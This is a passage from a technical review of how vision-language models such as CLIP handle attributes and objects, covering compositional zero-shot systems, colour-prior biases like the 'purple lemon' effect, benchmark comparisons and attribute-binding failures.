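Qu and colleagues' system, ClusPro, handles noun dependence by keeping several prototypes for each attribute and each object, without giving the attribute predictor the object's identity. In their example, "broken" means disconnected for a cord but suggests rugged terrain for a valley, so one average embedding for the word would fall somewhere between the two.

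ClusPro uses two small networks to extract an attribute feature and an object feature from CLIP's embedding of the image. It then groups the attribute features of all photographs labelled "broken", for example, into clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a prototype. Training moves each feature closer to its own prototype and away from the others, and ClusPro updates the prototypes as the features change. The prototypes add no computation at test time.

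ClusPro also trains the attribute features to be independent of the object, much as Atzmon and colleagues' penalty does. It therefore allows "broken" to have several looks but discourages its features from encoding which object is broken. This could cause errors when the same look indicates different states in different objects. If ripe bananas gave "ripe" a yellow prototype, a yellow cucumber might match it, even though the cucumber is overripe.

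Li and colleagues object that a fixed number of prototypes can't cover rare pairs or unusual examples. CLEAR applies their idea that viewers infer "old" from concrete cues such as cracks or wrinkles. A base model first scores all the attributes, objects and pairs. CLEAR keeps the highest-scoring attributes, which on C-GQA means the top tenth, or about 41 words. It then encodes a prompt like "a photo of ___", and a six-layer network uses the candidate words and the image patches to fill the blank with an embedding. CLEAR compares this embedding with every attribute in the dataset, not just the candidates, and adds the new scores to the old ones to re-rank the attributes. It does the same for objects.

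For example, if the base model's top attributes for a building were "weathered", "cracked" and "tall", the filled-in blank might be closest to "old". The network that infers the attribute doesn't receive the name of the recognised object. It can use the object's appearance because it has the image patches, but CLEAR's main context for an attribute is other attributes.

### Using the attribute to correct the object

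An attribute can also be evidence about the object. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Reasoning with Primitive Correction for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, built a system called PRPC that uses it this way. They trained Qwen3-VL, a model with eight billion parameters that answers questions about images in text, to write out five steps:

1. Name the object.
2. Name the attribute, given that object.
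3. Reconsider the object, given that attribute.
4. Reconsider the attribute, given the new object.
5. State the pair.

In one example, PRPC first labels the object in a photograph as a container. It then predicts the attribute "molten", changes the object to "metal" because something molten is more likely to be metal, and outputs "molten metal".

Correction improved accuracy more for objects than for attributes. On MIT-States, object accuracy rose from 35.1 percent in the first step to 41.0 in the last, while attribute accuracy rose from 21.4 to 22.4. On C-GQA, object accuracy rose by 2.3 points and attribute accuracy by 0.9.

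The evidence that the correcting steps are necessary is mixed. Chen and colleagues compared the full sequence with a version trained on only the first two steps, both before the final reinforcement-learning stage. On C-GQA, both had an AUC of 6.2, but the full sequence had a better harmonic mean (21.9 against 20.8). On MIT-States, the full sequence raised the AUC from 10.9 to 11.5 but lowered unseen accuracy from 28.5 to 25.0 percent.

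The finished system had an AUC of 7.3 on C-GQA and 11.5 on MIT-States, and Chen and colleagues didn't test it on UT-Zappos. These figures aren't comparable with those of the other systems because PRPC answers without a list of candidates, so its answers have no scores for the bias to adjust. Chen and colleagues instead calculated the AUC by embedding each answer with CLIP's text encoder and comparing it with the embedding of every label. Qwen3-VL without their training scored 5.2 on C-GQA by this measure.

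### Borrowing a change from another object

Shift by Analogy, the system that Liu and colleagues published in November 2026, tries to predict what an unseen pair looks like. For each seen pair, it calculates a residual r, the average embedding of the pair's photographs minus the embedding of its caption. It then estimates the residual for an unseen pair such as "sliced bread" by analogy:

r(sliced bread) ≈ r(sliced tomato) − r(fresh tomato) + r(fresh bread)

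The system averages all the analogies of this kind that the training pairs allow, adds the result to the caption embedding of "sliced bread", and refines the sum with a small network. It compares new photographs with both this estimate and the caption.

To see what the analogy leaves out, one can split each residual into an effect of the attribute, an effect of the object, and an interaction ε that belongs to the pair:

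r(a, o) = η(a) + ξ(o) + ε(a, o)

The estimate for sliced bread then contains the right effects for "sliced" and "bread", but its interaction terms are

ε(sliced, tomato) − ε(fresh, tomato) + ε(fresh, bread)

instead of ε(sliced, bread). In this formula, noun dependence is part of the interaction, so the system has to borrow it from other pairs. This could mislead it about ripe lemons if its only analogy came from coffee cherries, which turn red. The caption may prevent some of these errors, because CLIP's text encoder could already associate "ripe lemon" with yellow.

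For 400 unseen pairs in MIT-States, Liu and colleagues compared the estimates with the average embedding of the real photographs. The cosine similarity was 0.29 for captions alone and 0.54 for the refined estimates. Some of that improvement probably does not come from the analogy, because CLIP's captions and images lie in different regions of the space, and almost any typical residual would move a caption closer to the photographs.

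### Which system scores highest?

Li and colleagues compare their base model, ClusPro, CPF and CLEAR, all built on the same version of CLIP. They ran CPF themselves on MIT-States and UT-Zappos, because Wu and colleagues had published results for the CLIP version only on C-GQA. The scores are AUC:

| System | C-GQA, closed | C-GQA, open | UT-Zappos, closed | UT-Zappos, open | MIT-States, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
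| Base model | 11.0 | 2.6 | 37.8 | 32.5 | 21.8 |
| ClusPro | 14.9 | 3.0 | 46.6 | 39.5 | 23.8 |
| CPF | 15.4 | 3.6 | 45.8 | 36.6 | 23.4 |
| CLEAR | 16.6 | 4.6 | 46.3 | 38.1 | 24.0 |

CANet isn't in the table because it used an older and weaker image network. Its AUC was 3.3 on C-GQA and 33.1 on UT-Zappos.

CLEAR leads on C-GQA and ClusPro on UT-Zappos. Li and colleagues suggest that UT-Zappos has so few attributes and objects that a fixed set of prototypes can cover nearly all the ways they combine. The number of training photographs may also matter, because ClusPro has over a thousand per material on UT-Zappos but only about 65 per attribute on C-GQA, which is few to divide into clusters.

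Other systems have published higher scores. One is CAMS, which Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CAMS*, describe. *DIFFCZSL* includes a separate run of CAMS and a version with extra training signals from an image generator. *FlowComposer* is an addition to Troika, an older CLIP-based system that scores the attribute, the object and the pair in separate branches. The closed-world AUCs are:

| System | C-GQA | UT-Zappos | MIT-States |
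|---|---|---|---|
| CAMS, as published | 17.4 | 47.4 | 24.2 |
| CAMS, run for *DIFFCZSL* | 15.8 | 45.0 | 23.4 |
| CAMS with image-generator signals | 16.2 | 46.1 | 24.0 |
| Troika with FlowComposer | 15.9 | 46.7 | 23.4 |
| Shift by Analogy | 17.3 | 45.5 | 24.3 |

The two runs of CAMS differ by 1.6 points on C-GQA, more than the 1.2 points between CLEAR and CPF. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the CAMS gap, because when *FlowComposer* repeated its training with five random starting points, the standard deviation on C-GQA was only 0.1. Differences in how each team set up and tuned the system are a more likely cause, and they make small leads in tables like these hard to trust. On UT-Zappos, the repeated training gave a standard deviation of 0.3, as large as ClusPro's lead over CLEAR.

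### Does knowing the object explain the gains?

Wang et al. and Wu et al. credit their results to making the attribute depend on the object. The best evidence comes from ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system at a time.

Without the networks that adjust the attributes, CANet's AUC fell from 3.3 to 3.1 on C-GQA and from 33.1 to 31.7 on UT-Zappos. On C-GQA, the adjustment raised the best accuracy on attributes from 14.8 to 17.5 percent but lowered the best accuracy on objects from 27.8 to 22.3 percent. When the hyper learner received only the name of the recognised object, without the image, AUC was 2.9 on C-GQA and 30.1 on UT-Zappos. Both scores are lower than those with no adjustment, which suggests that the object's name is not the main source of the improvement.

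Wu and colleagues tested what should guide CPF's attention to patches, using a version without CLIP. The closed-world AUCs on C-GQA were:

| Version of CPF | AUC |
|---|---|
| Object feature from the image guides attention | 8.2 |
| Object words guide attention | 7.7 |
| Attribute words guide attention | 7.6 |
| No guidance, all patches averaged | 7.1 |
| Object feature, but no patches from earlier layers | 6.7 |

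Guidance by attribute words gave almost half the total gain over averaging, and guidance by object words gave only slightly more. The object feature helped most, but it includes a summary of the whole image, so it may already contain the colour or texture that CPF is trying to identify. Wu and colleagues explain the result similarly, saying that visual features capture properties of the attributes. The patches with fine detail made the biggest difference in the table, raising the score from 6.7 to 8.2.

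CLEAR's gains also have several sources. On C-GQA, adding the candidate words raised the AUC from 11.0 to 14.2, adding the image patches raised it to 15.6, and encoding the blank with CLIP raised it to 16.6. The first step also added the six-layer network, so the extra capacity may account for part of that step's gain. But the choice of candidates seems to matter, because performance fell when the list included every attribute.

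CAMS is the clearest evidence that a system does not need to condition the attribute on the object. It uses separate networks for the attribute and the object and multiplies their probabilities, yet both of its scores on C-GQA are higher than CPF's. *DIFFCZSL* raised Troika's score from 12.4 to 14.3 without passing the recognised object to the attribute branch, although its training signals came from the correct pair as a whole.

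But these systems don't treat attributes and objects as wholly independent. CAMS also scores whole pairs, using CLIP's text encoder to encode the two words together, so these scores could reflect how the attribute's meaning depends on the noun. With only its attribute and object branches, CAMS had an AUC of 15.6 on MIT-States, compared with 24.2 for the full system. Whole-pair scoring can't explain why CLEAR beats its base model, though, because the base model also uses it.

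Separate branches can also share information by accident. *FlowComposer* used Troika's attribute features to guess the object and was right 3.9 percent of the time on MIT-States, compared with 0.5 percent for random guessing. The attribute branch therefore held a little information about the object. Removing the part of Troika that separates the features lowered its AUC on C-GQA from 12.5 to 11.2, so partial separation still helped.

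Chen and colleagues came closer to a direct test by naming a wrong but similar object in the question to PRPC. Although PRPC often ignored it, its accuracy on attributes in the second step fell from 34.7 to 28.3 percent on C-GQA and from 21.4 to 15.4 percent on MIT-States, but hardly changed on a third dataset, VAW-CZSL. So the object PRPC identifies can affect its answer about the attribute, unless any false statement in the question would lower its accuracy. The drop also doesn't show that naming the correct object would improve accuracy by the same amount. To find out, one could give the system the correct object, a wrong one or none, and compare the effect on words such as "ripe" with that on words such as "wooden".

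### One label per photograph

C-GQA, like MIT-States, records only one pair for each photograph, even when several are true. PRPC's listed failures on C-GQA include predicting "metal spoon" for a photograph labelled "black spoon" and "hazy mountain" for one labelled "large mountain", though neither prediction contradicts the label.

Recording only one label when several are correct lowers the highest score a system can reach. Suppose every photograph had two equally good labels, both seen in training or both unseen, and the dataset recorded one at random. A system that recognised everything perfectly would still be right only half the time on both seen and unseen pairs, for an AUC of 25. The best systems score about 24 on MIT-States. They are surely not perfect, but nobody can tell from the score how many of their errors are real mistakes and how many are correct labels that the dataset didn't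 record.

Better labels can change the scores more than a better system does. *WARM-CAT* (2026) uses a refined version of MIT-States, on which plain CLIP has an AUC of 19.6, compared with 11.0 on the original. CLEAR improved on its base model by only 2.2 points on the original dataset. (If the refined version also has fewer candidate pairs, that would explain part of CLIP's higher score.)

Single labels also make it harder to interpret the benefit of information about the object. In Wu and colleagues' example of an image with both "blue" and "striped" things, this information is supposed to determine which word belongs in the answer. If the stripes are on a shirt and the blue is in the sky, choosing "striped" for the shirt is attribute binding. But if the shirt is blue and striped, both answers are true, and the system has to predict which one is the recorded label. A system could learn from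 the training labels that annotators usually mention the colour of a shirt and the posture of a zebra. Information about the object would then raise its score even if "blue" looked the same on every object.

Asking a yes-or-no question about each attribute would remove this advantage. If a system were asked separately whether the shirt is blue and whether it is striped, knowing which word an annotator had preferred would not help it. The dataset would need labels for absent attributes as well as present ones.

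## When an object's typical colour overrides the image

A system that recognises a lemon can use the noun in two ways when it names the fruit's colour. The first is noun dependence, where the noun helps determine which shades count as yellow. For example, a lemon the cream colour of a yellow Labrador's coat would not count as yellow. The second is an expectation about typical colour, which lets the system predict that the lemon is yellow before it has processed the colour.

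Bayes' rule separates them. For a colour word c, an image x and a noun n,

p(c | x, n) ∝ p(x | c, n) × p(c | n)

The noun appears in both factors. The first is the probability that a yellow lemon, for example, would produce this image, which depends on the light and on what people mean by "yellow lemon". The second is how often lemons are yellow. Atzmon and colleagues' causal model keeps a version of the first factor and drops the second.

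Suppose that every banana is either yellow or blue, and that one in 100 is blue. In dim light, a camera produces an image that is twice as likely to come from a blue banana as from a yellow one. The odds of blue are then 2 to 99, a probability of about 2 percent. A system that went by the image alone would answer "blue" and nearly always be wrong. In good light, the image might be 2,000 times as likely to come from a blue banana, and "blue" is the better answer even though blue bananas are rare.

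| Photograph | Odds for blue from the image alone | Expected share of blue bananas | Probability of blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | 2 to 1 | 1 in 100 | 2% |
| Clear | 2,000 to 1 | 1 in 100 | 95% |
| Clear | 2,000 to 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 2% |
| Dim | 2 to 1 | 1 in 2 | 67% |

So it isn't a mistake in itself to expect bananas to be yellow. The expectation misleads when it is too strong, as in the third row, where the system answers "yellow" to a clear photograph of a blue banana. It also misleads when blue bananas are more common in a test than in ordinary life. The last row gives the right calculation for a test in which half the bananas are blue. A system that kept its ordinary expectation would do badly on that test, even though it would do well in a real kitchen.

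A bright blue banana is blue by anyone's standard. If a system calls it yellow in good light, a wrong standard for which shades of banana count as blue can't be the reason. Answers about borderline shades are harder to interpret. A system that calls copper hair "brown" may have the wrong standard for red hair, or it may have the right standard and rely too heavily on brown hair being more common. The same doubt applies to people. Mitterer and de Ruiter's participants called one shade orange on a carrot and yellow on a banana, and either factor in the formula could produce that result.

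### Purple lemons

Given a picture of a lemon beside an eggplant, CLIP scores the caption "purple lemon" higher than "yellow lemon", although yellow is both the lemon's usual colour and its colour in the picture. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) call this the concept association bias.

They made 494 images by placing photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side. CLIP then had to complete a sentence such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is…" with red, yellow, purple, green or orange. When a picture contained one object, CLIP was right 92.9 percent of the time. With two objects it was right 1.1 percent of the time, far below the 20 percent expected from guessing, and it named the other object's colour 93.2 percent of the time.

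Yamada and colleagues suggest that CLIP treats the picture and the caption each as a bag of concepts. The word "lemon" already accounts for the lemon and its yellow colour, but not for the eggplant. "Purple" is so closely associated with eggplants that adding it to the caption partly accounts for the eggplant too.

An invented example shows how this could happen with vectors. Let lemon be (1, 0), eggplant (0, 1), yellow (0.5, 0), purple (0, 0.5), and the picture of both objects (1, 1). Each caption's vector is the sum of its words' vectors.

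| Caption | Vector | Dot product with the image | Cosine with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow lemon | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| Purple lemon | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| Yellow eggplant | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| Purple eggplant | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0.71 |

The dot products are all equal, but the wrong colour gives the higher cosine for both objects. Adding "purple" turns the lemon's vector towards the image, while adding "yellow" lengthens it without turning it towards the image. CLIP's caption vectors are only roughly sums, so this example illustrates the explanation but doesn't prove it.

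The explanation predicts that the bias will disappear when objects don't have their typical colours. To test this, Yamada and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to make pictures of fruit and vegetables in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon and a green eggplant. CLIP still named the colour of a single object correctly about 80 percent of the time. With two objects, it gave the right colour 43.6 percent of the time and the other object's colour 51.7 percent of the time, close to a random choice between the two. Recolouring the original photographs gave a similar pattern, so the result isn't specific to generated pictures.

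When asked about the lemon, CLIP gives the correct word for the eggplant's colour, so the bias does not come from getting the word's meaning wrong. The lemon's typical colour is not overriding the image either, because a system that ignored the picture and gave the usual colour of lemons would have been right. The relevant expectation is about the eggplant's colour. The near-random answers for unnatural colours point to a more general difficulty in matching attributes to objects.

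The wording of the caption made little difference. The bias remained when the caption was "The color of [color] is [object]", and even when it stated that the object was *not* that colour. The bias also appears in ordinary photographs. Yamada and colleagues inspected 100 of CLIP's errors on colour questions from a standard visual question-answering benchmark and attributed roughly half to this bias. In one, a banana appears alongside black-and-white portraits, and CLIP labels the banana black.

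Models that generate text word by word did better. One of them, OFA, gave the right colour for 85.5 percent of the pairs of natural fruit and the other object's colour for 7.8 percent. For a version of BLIP-2 that includes a large language model, the figures were 60.4 and 37.7 percent. These models differ from CLIP in design, data and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

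A repair to CLIP had a revealing side effect. Yamada and colleagues added a layer that processes the image and the text together, and trained it on questions about pictures while leaving the rest of CLIP unchanged:

| Answer | CLIP, natural colours | CLIP with the layer, natural colours | CLIP, unnatural colours | CLIP with the layer, unnatural colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right colour | 1.1% | 35.2% | 43.6% | 21.6% |
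| Other object's colour | 93.2% | 9.4% | 51.7% | 7.7% |
| Neither | 5.7% | 55.4% | 4.7% | 70.7% |

The layer almost removed the original bias, but it halved accuracy on unnatural colours. Yamada and colleagues conclude that the extra training mainly taught CLIP which colours usually go with which objects. If so, the layer replaced the original bias with a new one, which led CLIP to answer "yellow" for a red lemon. But this can explain only some of the wrong answers. For fruit in its natural colours, the usual colour is the right answer, yet in more than half of the cases CLIP with the added layer still named a colour that neither object had.

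### White, grey and black

The five answer options in the lemon experiment didn't include white, grey or black, which seem to be especially hard for CLIP. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2024), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, tested CLIP on artificial images and found that it labels coloured images correctly but rarely gives white, grey or black as a colour. It also tends to prioritise written text over other visual information, which they measured with a version of the Stroop test, in which the word "green" might appear in red letters. They found many units in the network that respond to text and fewer that respond to a colour in both pictures and words.

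If CLIP seldom answers "white" even for a plain white patch, it may not call snow white either. In that case, finding that CLIP never calls a pale elephant white would not show that it judges elephants by the whiteness of snow, or anything else about the effect of the noun. CLIP has the same problem with "grey", the obvious wrong answer, so it is hard to predict which of the two words it would choose for the elephant.

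Snow is a complicated control, however. If the bag-of-concepts account is right, "white" adds little to a caption that already contains "snow". For a photograph of a snowfield under a clear sky, "blue snow" might then score higher than "white snow", because "blue" matches the sky. None of the studies discussed here tested this, but it follows from the same reasoning as the purple lemon example.

A better test would look at changes in the score. One could measure how much the score for "white" rises from a photograph of a grey elephant to one of a pale elephant, and compare that with the rise from a grey wall to an equally pale wall. A general reluctance to answer "white" would affect all four scores and should largely cancel out. A larger rise for the elephant would suggest that CLIP adjusts the standard to the noun. (CLIP doesn't avoid these words altogether, as the black banana shows.)

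### Blue mangoes

An expectation about colour can also affect which object a system recognises. If mangoes are never blue, blue skin is evidence that the fruit is something else. Li, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *NEMO*, measured how much this matters. They collected 450 ordinary photographs of 45 kinds of fruit from the internet and used the image generator DALL-E 3 to make 450 pictures of the same fruits in colours they don't naturally have. They then asked 26 models to name the object, either freely or from four options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and three of the models:

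| | Named freely, usual colour | Named freely, altered colour | Four options, usual colour | Four options, altered colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.6 | 87.3 | 98.7 | 88.3 |
| InternVL2-26B | 79.3 | 53.3 | 96.0 | 80.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Qwen-32B | 58.0 | 35.8 | 93.8 | 72.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 42.0 | 24.9 | 77.2 | 43.4 |

People lost about ten points, and these models lost between 15 and 34. Some of the drop is reasonable, because colour helps to distinguish fruits. Some may have nothing to do with colour, because the ordinary fruits are photographs and the altered ones are generated pictures, and a mango with a slightly wrong shape or texture would also be harder to recognise. Li and colleagues checked by hand that the altered fruits were still recognisable, but people's lower scores suggest that they were harder to recognise than the ordinary ones.

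The models' image encoders did better on their own than as parts of the full models. The encoders therefore captured some of the information needed to recognise a blue mango, but the rest of the system didn't use it. A larger language model didn't reliably help, and Li and colleagues found that it could weaken the image encoder during training.

The questions never ask about colour, and a model could fail to name the mango but still describe its colour perfectly, so the results can't show whether a model has the right meaning for "blue". They are evidence that models strongly link objects with their usual colours, subject to the caveat about the generated pictures.

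### Asking newer models about the colour itself

In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) present ContraSense, a benchmark of 4,698 questions about generated pictures that break ordinary expectations, such as a black banana. One analysis uses only questions whose answers go against what usually occurs. On its colour questions, which have five options each, model scores ranged from 27 percent for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision to 46 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GPT-4.1 scored 35 percent and GPT-4o 32 percent. People scored 96 percent on the benchmark as a whole.

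A tendency to answer with the typical colour is only one possible explanation for these numbers. Every picture contains at least two objects, so a model may have given the colour of the wrong one. Lin and colleagues attribute the errors either to linking a colour with the wrong object or to interference from prior expectations, without deciding between them. The models also favoured certain answer positions, mostly A and C, and avoided E. Counting how often a wrong answer was the object's usual colour, and how often it was the colour of another object in the picture, would help to separate these causes.

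Lin and colleagues also replaced the pictures with random noise and asked the models common-sense questions about normal scenes. The models still got more than 95 percent right on average. Ordinary pictures are therefore little use for testing whether a model processes images correctly, because a model that can answer without the picture will pass either way.

The clearest evidence of a strong expectation comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. They asked models to choose an animal's colour from six options. Some animals had their usual colour and others were recoloured. A picture went into the test only if two people who didn't know the intended answer agreed on the animal's colour, so the shades were not borderline. Each question concerned a single animal, so the model is unlikely to have taken the colour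 from another object.

Wang and colleagues then put 16 worked examples into the prompt, each with a picture, the question and the right answer. If a model can't recognise the colours, a few examples are unlikely to help much. If it can but relies too much on what it expects, examples might change its answers. The table shows the change in accuracy for four sizes of Qwen3-VL, in percentage points:

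| Model size (billions of parameters) | Usual colour | Altered colour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +6.2 | +0.3 |
| 8 | +3.3 | +6.7 |
| 32 | −3.8 | +15.3 |
| 235 | +2.3 | +18.9 |

The two larger models improved mainly on the recoloured animals, so they must already have been able to extract the colours from the pictures. The small change for ordinary animals is weaker evidence than it looks, because the larger models were already near their ceiling on those pictures.

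The examples may have worked by changing the models' expectations about colour. Wang and colleagues mixed ordinary and recoloured animals in the examples, in equal numbers where they could. A model that adjusted its expectations sensibly would treat odd colours as common in this test, as in the last row of the banana table, and would rely more on the picture. If this explanation is right, the original errors came from the models' expectations.

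A second experiment avoids the issue because it uses no examples. Wang and colleagues identified the parts of the model's image representation that supported the expected answer, and blocked the model from using them. Accuracy on the colour questions rose by 15.0 points for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and by 9.2 points for Gemma-4 31B. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts helped less. So information that supported the usual colour was causing some of the errors.

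A model can also represent both the colour in the picture and the object's usual colour. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 pictures of recoloured everyday objects, including a blue strawberry and an orange elephant. One prompt asks for the colour in the picture and another asks what colour the object usually is. The analysis covers only pictures for which the model answers both prompts correctly, for example "blue" and then "red" for the strawberry. In these cases, the wording of the question determines which colour the model gives. Because of this selection, the results don't show how often a model confuses the two colours.

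All of these models are weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on questions that people find easy, and the five best answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Forty of the 544 questions concern colour, and that category's description includes "resisting lighting artifacts or common priors". However, the published example is about the colours of letters in a sign, and letters have no typical colour.

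Kelly and colleagues report scores for vision as a whole, but no separate accuracy for colour and no count of errors about attributes. The vision scores measure how often a model gets four related questions right on four tries each. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62.4 percent. More reasoning raised the colour score by only 4.9 points on average, compared with 29.7 for logical deduction. In 8 percent of wrong answers, the models answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. Kelly and colleagues' example is a well-known riddle with one detail changed. This error resembles calling a blue banana yellow, but it isn't evidence that these models do so.

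### Asking for a shade

The experiments on unusual colours mostly use colours that clearly fit their names, so they can show whether a model favours an object's typical colour, but not whether it misapplies the colour word to that object. Testing an image generator could show both, because it has to produce a particular shade. If a generator given "a white elephant" draws a grey animal, the typical colour has probably overridden the request. If it draws a snow-white one, it has followed the word but used the wrong shade, at least if the user wanted a realistic animal. A beige-pink elephant would suggest that it has adjusted "white" to the noun.

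Researchers who needed pictures of oddly coloured things have also provided some evidence about image generators. For ContraSense, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write captions that broke expectations and had the generator FLUX.1-dev draw them. They kept 4,698 samples, or 26 percent, from 18,000 pictures with captions. The most common problem with the pictures was that they didn't fully match their captions. But five human reviewers also removed samples with faulty questions and pictures in which the relevant object was too small, so the 26 percent is not the generator's success rate. The captions also asked for much besides colour, such as floating pianos and giant cats.

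Simple requests for colour didn't always work either. Li and colleagues gave DALL-E 3 only a colour and a fruit, but still had to check the results by hand and regenerate some. Yamada and colleagues generated four pictures for each combination of colour and fruit or vegetable and discarded the bad ones. Neither team reported how many pictures failed because the fruit came out in its usual colour. Stable Diffusion drew bananas in their usual yellow for *WINOVIZ*'s scene about a rotten one, but that prompt never mentioned brown.

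Discarding failed pictures also affects the tests built from the remaining ones. If a generator can draw a blue mango but not a blue pomegranate, the blue pomegranate may be left out of the test or replaced with one in another colour. The test would then contain the combinations of object and colour that were easiest for that generator to draw, which may also be easier for other models to recognise.

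*When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) addresses the question of meaning more directly. It fills in black-and-white drawings of objects with typical or altered colours and compares how people and vision-language models judge them. The main result, given in the title, is that people follow introspective rules and the models don't. A model that broke its own rule for "red" might be using the word inconsistently, or it might be counting a partly red apple as red because apples usually are. If it broke the rule only for typically red objects, the second explanation would be more likely.

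Finding a wrong meaning would require measuring the shades themselves. A researcher could ask a generator for red hair, a red car and a red tomato, record the colours it produces, and have people judge whether each picture fits its phrase. If all three were bright scarlet, that would suggest the generator applies a single standard for "red". Brown hair would suggest that it had used a common hair colour instead of the requested one.

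## Matching attributes to the right object in a scene

*Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP* (Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox, 2025) gives the example of a picture of a yellow submarine and a blue bus. CLIP cannot reliably choose between the captions "a yellow submarine and a blue bus" and "a blue submarine and a yellow bus". Both captions contain the same words, so the choice depends entirely on matching each colour to its object, which is called attribute binding.

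Binding, or matching an attribute to the right object, is independent of knowing how the attribute word's meaning changes with the noun. A system with one fixed standard for "red" can bind perfectly by measuring the colour inside each object's outline. A system that knows copper counts as red for hair can still make a binding error, such as judging the hair by the colour of a neighbouring coat.

A model that treats a caption as an unordered set of concepts can't solve the submarine problem. Both captions give it the set {yellow, blue, submarine, bus}, and adding up one vector per word gives the same total for both. Researchers call this bag-of-words behaviour. It does no harm when the picture contains only a submarine, because {yellow, submarine} and {blue, submarine} are different sets and only one of them fits. (CLIP's purple lemons are a related error, in which typical colours pull the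 answer towards the wrong object.)

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on computer-generated cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones in eight colours. When a picture contained one object, CLIP picked the right label out of 32 in 81 percent of cases on one test set and 87 percent on another. When it contained two, such as a yellow cube and a cyan cone, CLIP chose from five labels, of which one was right, two were unrelated, and two had the colours swapped ("yellow cone" and "cyan cube"). Accuracy fell to 22 and 34 percent. A model that recognised every colour and shape but could not tell which colour went with which shape would rule out the unrelated labels and guess among the other three, scoring 33 percent.

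### What each embedding contains

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found evidence that CLIP does record which colour belongs to which object. On three sets of synthetic scenes, CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped only 50 to 56 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. They then trained a linear classifier for each kind of object to predict its colour from CLIP's embedding of the whole scene. On held-out combinations of coloured shapes, the classifiers were right 96 percent of the time from the image embedding and 100 percent from the caption embedding, compared with 12 percent for guessing among the eight colours.

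A harder test used pictures full of green spheres and red cubes, and half of the pictures also contained one red sphere. "Red", "green", "sphere" and "cube" apply to every picture, so a representation that only listed the concepts present would hardly change when the red sphere was added. A linear classifier on the image embedding still detected the red sphere more than 80 percent of the time with up to 35 objects in the picture. Matching the same pictures to captions was no better than chance.

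Some of this information is there before any training. In later work by the same team, a classifier could identify the objects in a scene 71 percent of the time from an image network with random weights, compared with 96 percent from CLIP. For text, the figures were 60 and 100 percent. Training evidently adds a good deal of information, but a classifier's success doesn't show that CLIP uses what the classifier finds.

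The image and text embeddings can both record which colour belongs to which object, but comparing them can still lose this binding. In an invented example, the first number in each embedding records which colours and objects are present. The image encoder records the binding in the second number, and the text encoder records it in the third.

| | Caption: yellow submarine, blue bus (1, 0, 1) | Caption: blue submarine, yellow bus (1, 0, −1) |
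|---|---|---|
| Picture: yellow submarine, blue bus (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Picture: blue submarine, yellow bus (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

All four dot products are equal. If a matrix moves the third number of each caption to the second position, the correct pairs score 2 and the wrong pairs score 0.

Koishigarina and colleagues learned such a matrix, A, and replaced CLIP's usual score with

image · (A × caption)

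The researchers left CLIP unchanged and trained a matrix to transform its text embeddings, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. Accuracy on the synthetic scenes rose to between 94 and 97 percent. A matrix cannot separate two captions with identical embeddings, so the text embeddings must already contain information about which attribute belongs to which object. The gains on photographs were smaller. On the swapped captions of SugarCrepe, a standard benchmark, accuracy rose from 62 to 74 percent, and CLIP with the matrix was slightly worse at recognising single objects.

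### Captions that rarely require binding

Gurung and colleagues point to the training data to explain why the two encoders record binding differently. CLIP needs binding during training only if a batch contains two pictures with much the same concepts in different arrangements. Suppose each picture shows two digits, drawn at random from ten digits and seven colours, and the captions mention nothing else. The chance that another picture has the same two digits with their colours swapped is 2/70², or 1 in 2,450. In a batch of 16, a given picture would have such a counterpart about 0.6 percent of the time.

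To test the idea, they trained small CLIP models from scratch on pictures of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, rotation, thickness and two other attributes. They labelled 100 captioned web images by hand to find realistic settings for the data, then looked for the settings that produced the best binding. A test picture counted only if the model recognised the attribute on both digits, so errors of recognition don't lower the scores. The table gives the percentage of correct choices between the true caption and a swapped one:

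| Training data | Model and batch | Colour | Size | Rotation | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Small | 50 | 54 | 51 | 50 |
| Realistic | Large | 55 | 65 | 74 | 55 |
| Ideal | Small | 95 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Ideal | Large | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |

In the ideal data, every picture shows two digits, every caption describes both, and neither digit is more prominent than the other. Captions give an average of 3.5 attributes per digit. With fewer, cases that require binding are too rare, and with more, the set of words is distinctive enough to identify the picture without binding.

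Prominent objects harmed binding the most. If one object stands out and the caption always mentions it first, a model can match the image to the caption by that object alone and neglect the rest. Binding was very poor when more than three quarters of the pictures had a prominent object, and more than 90 percent of the hand-labelled web images had one.

The models recognised colour easily, but it was often harder to bind to the right object than other attributes were. Gurung and colleagues suggest that this is because colour is too informative. It had seven possible values, more than any other attribute, so the models could usually find the right caption from the colours present, without matching each colour to its object.

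Adding swapped captions to the realistic data as wrong answers raised colour binding to 77 percent, well short of the 95 percent that a small model reached with ideal data. Swapped captions may also be unnecessary. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) describes a method that trains on individual concepts without them, and reports its main improvement in attribute-object binding.

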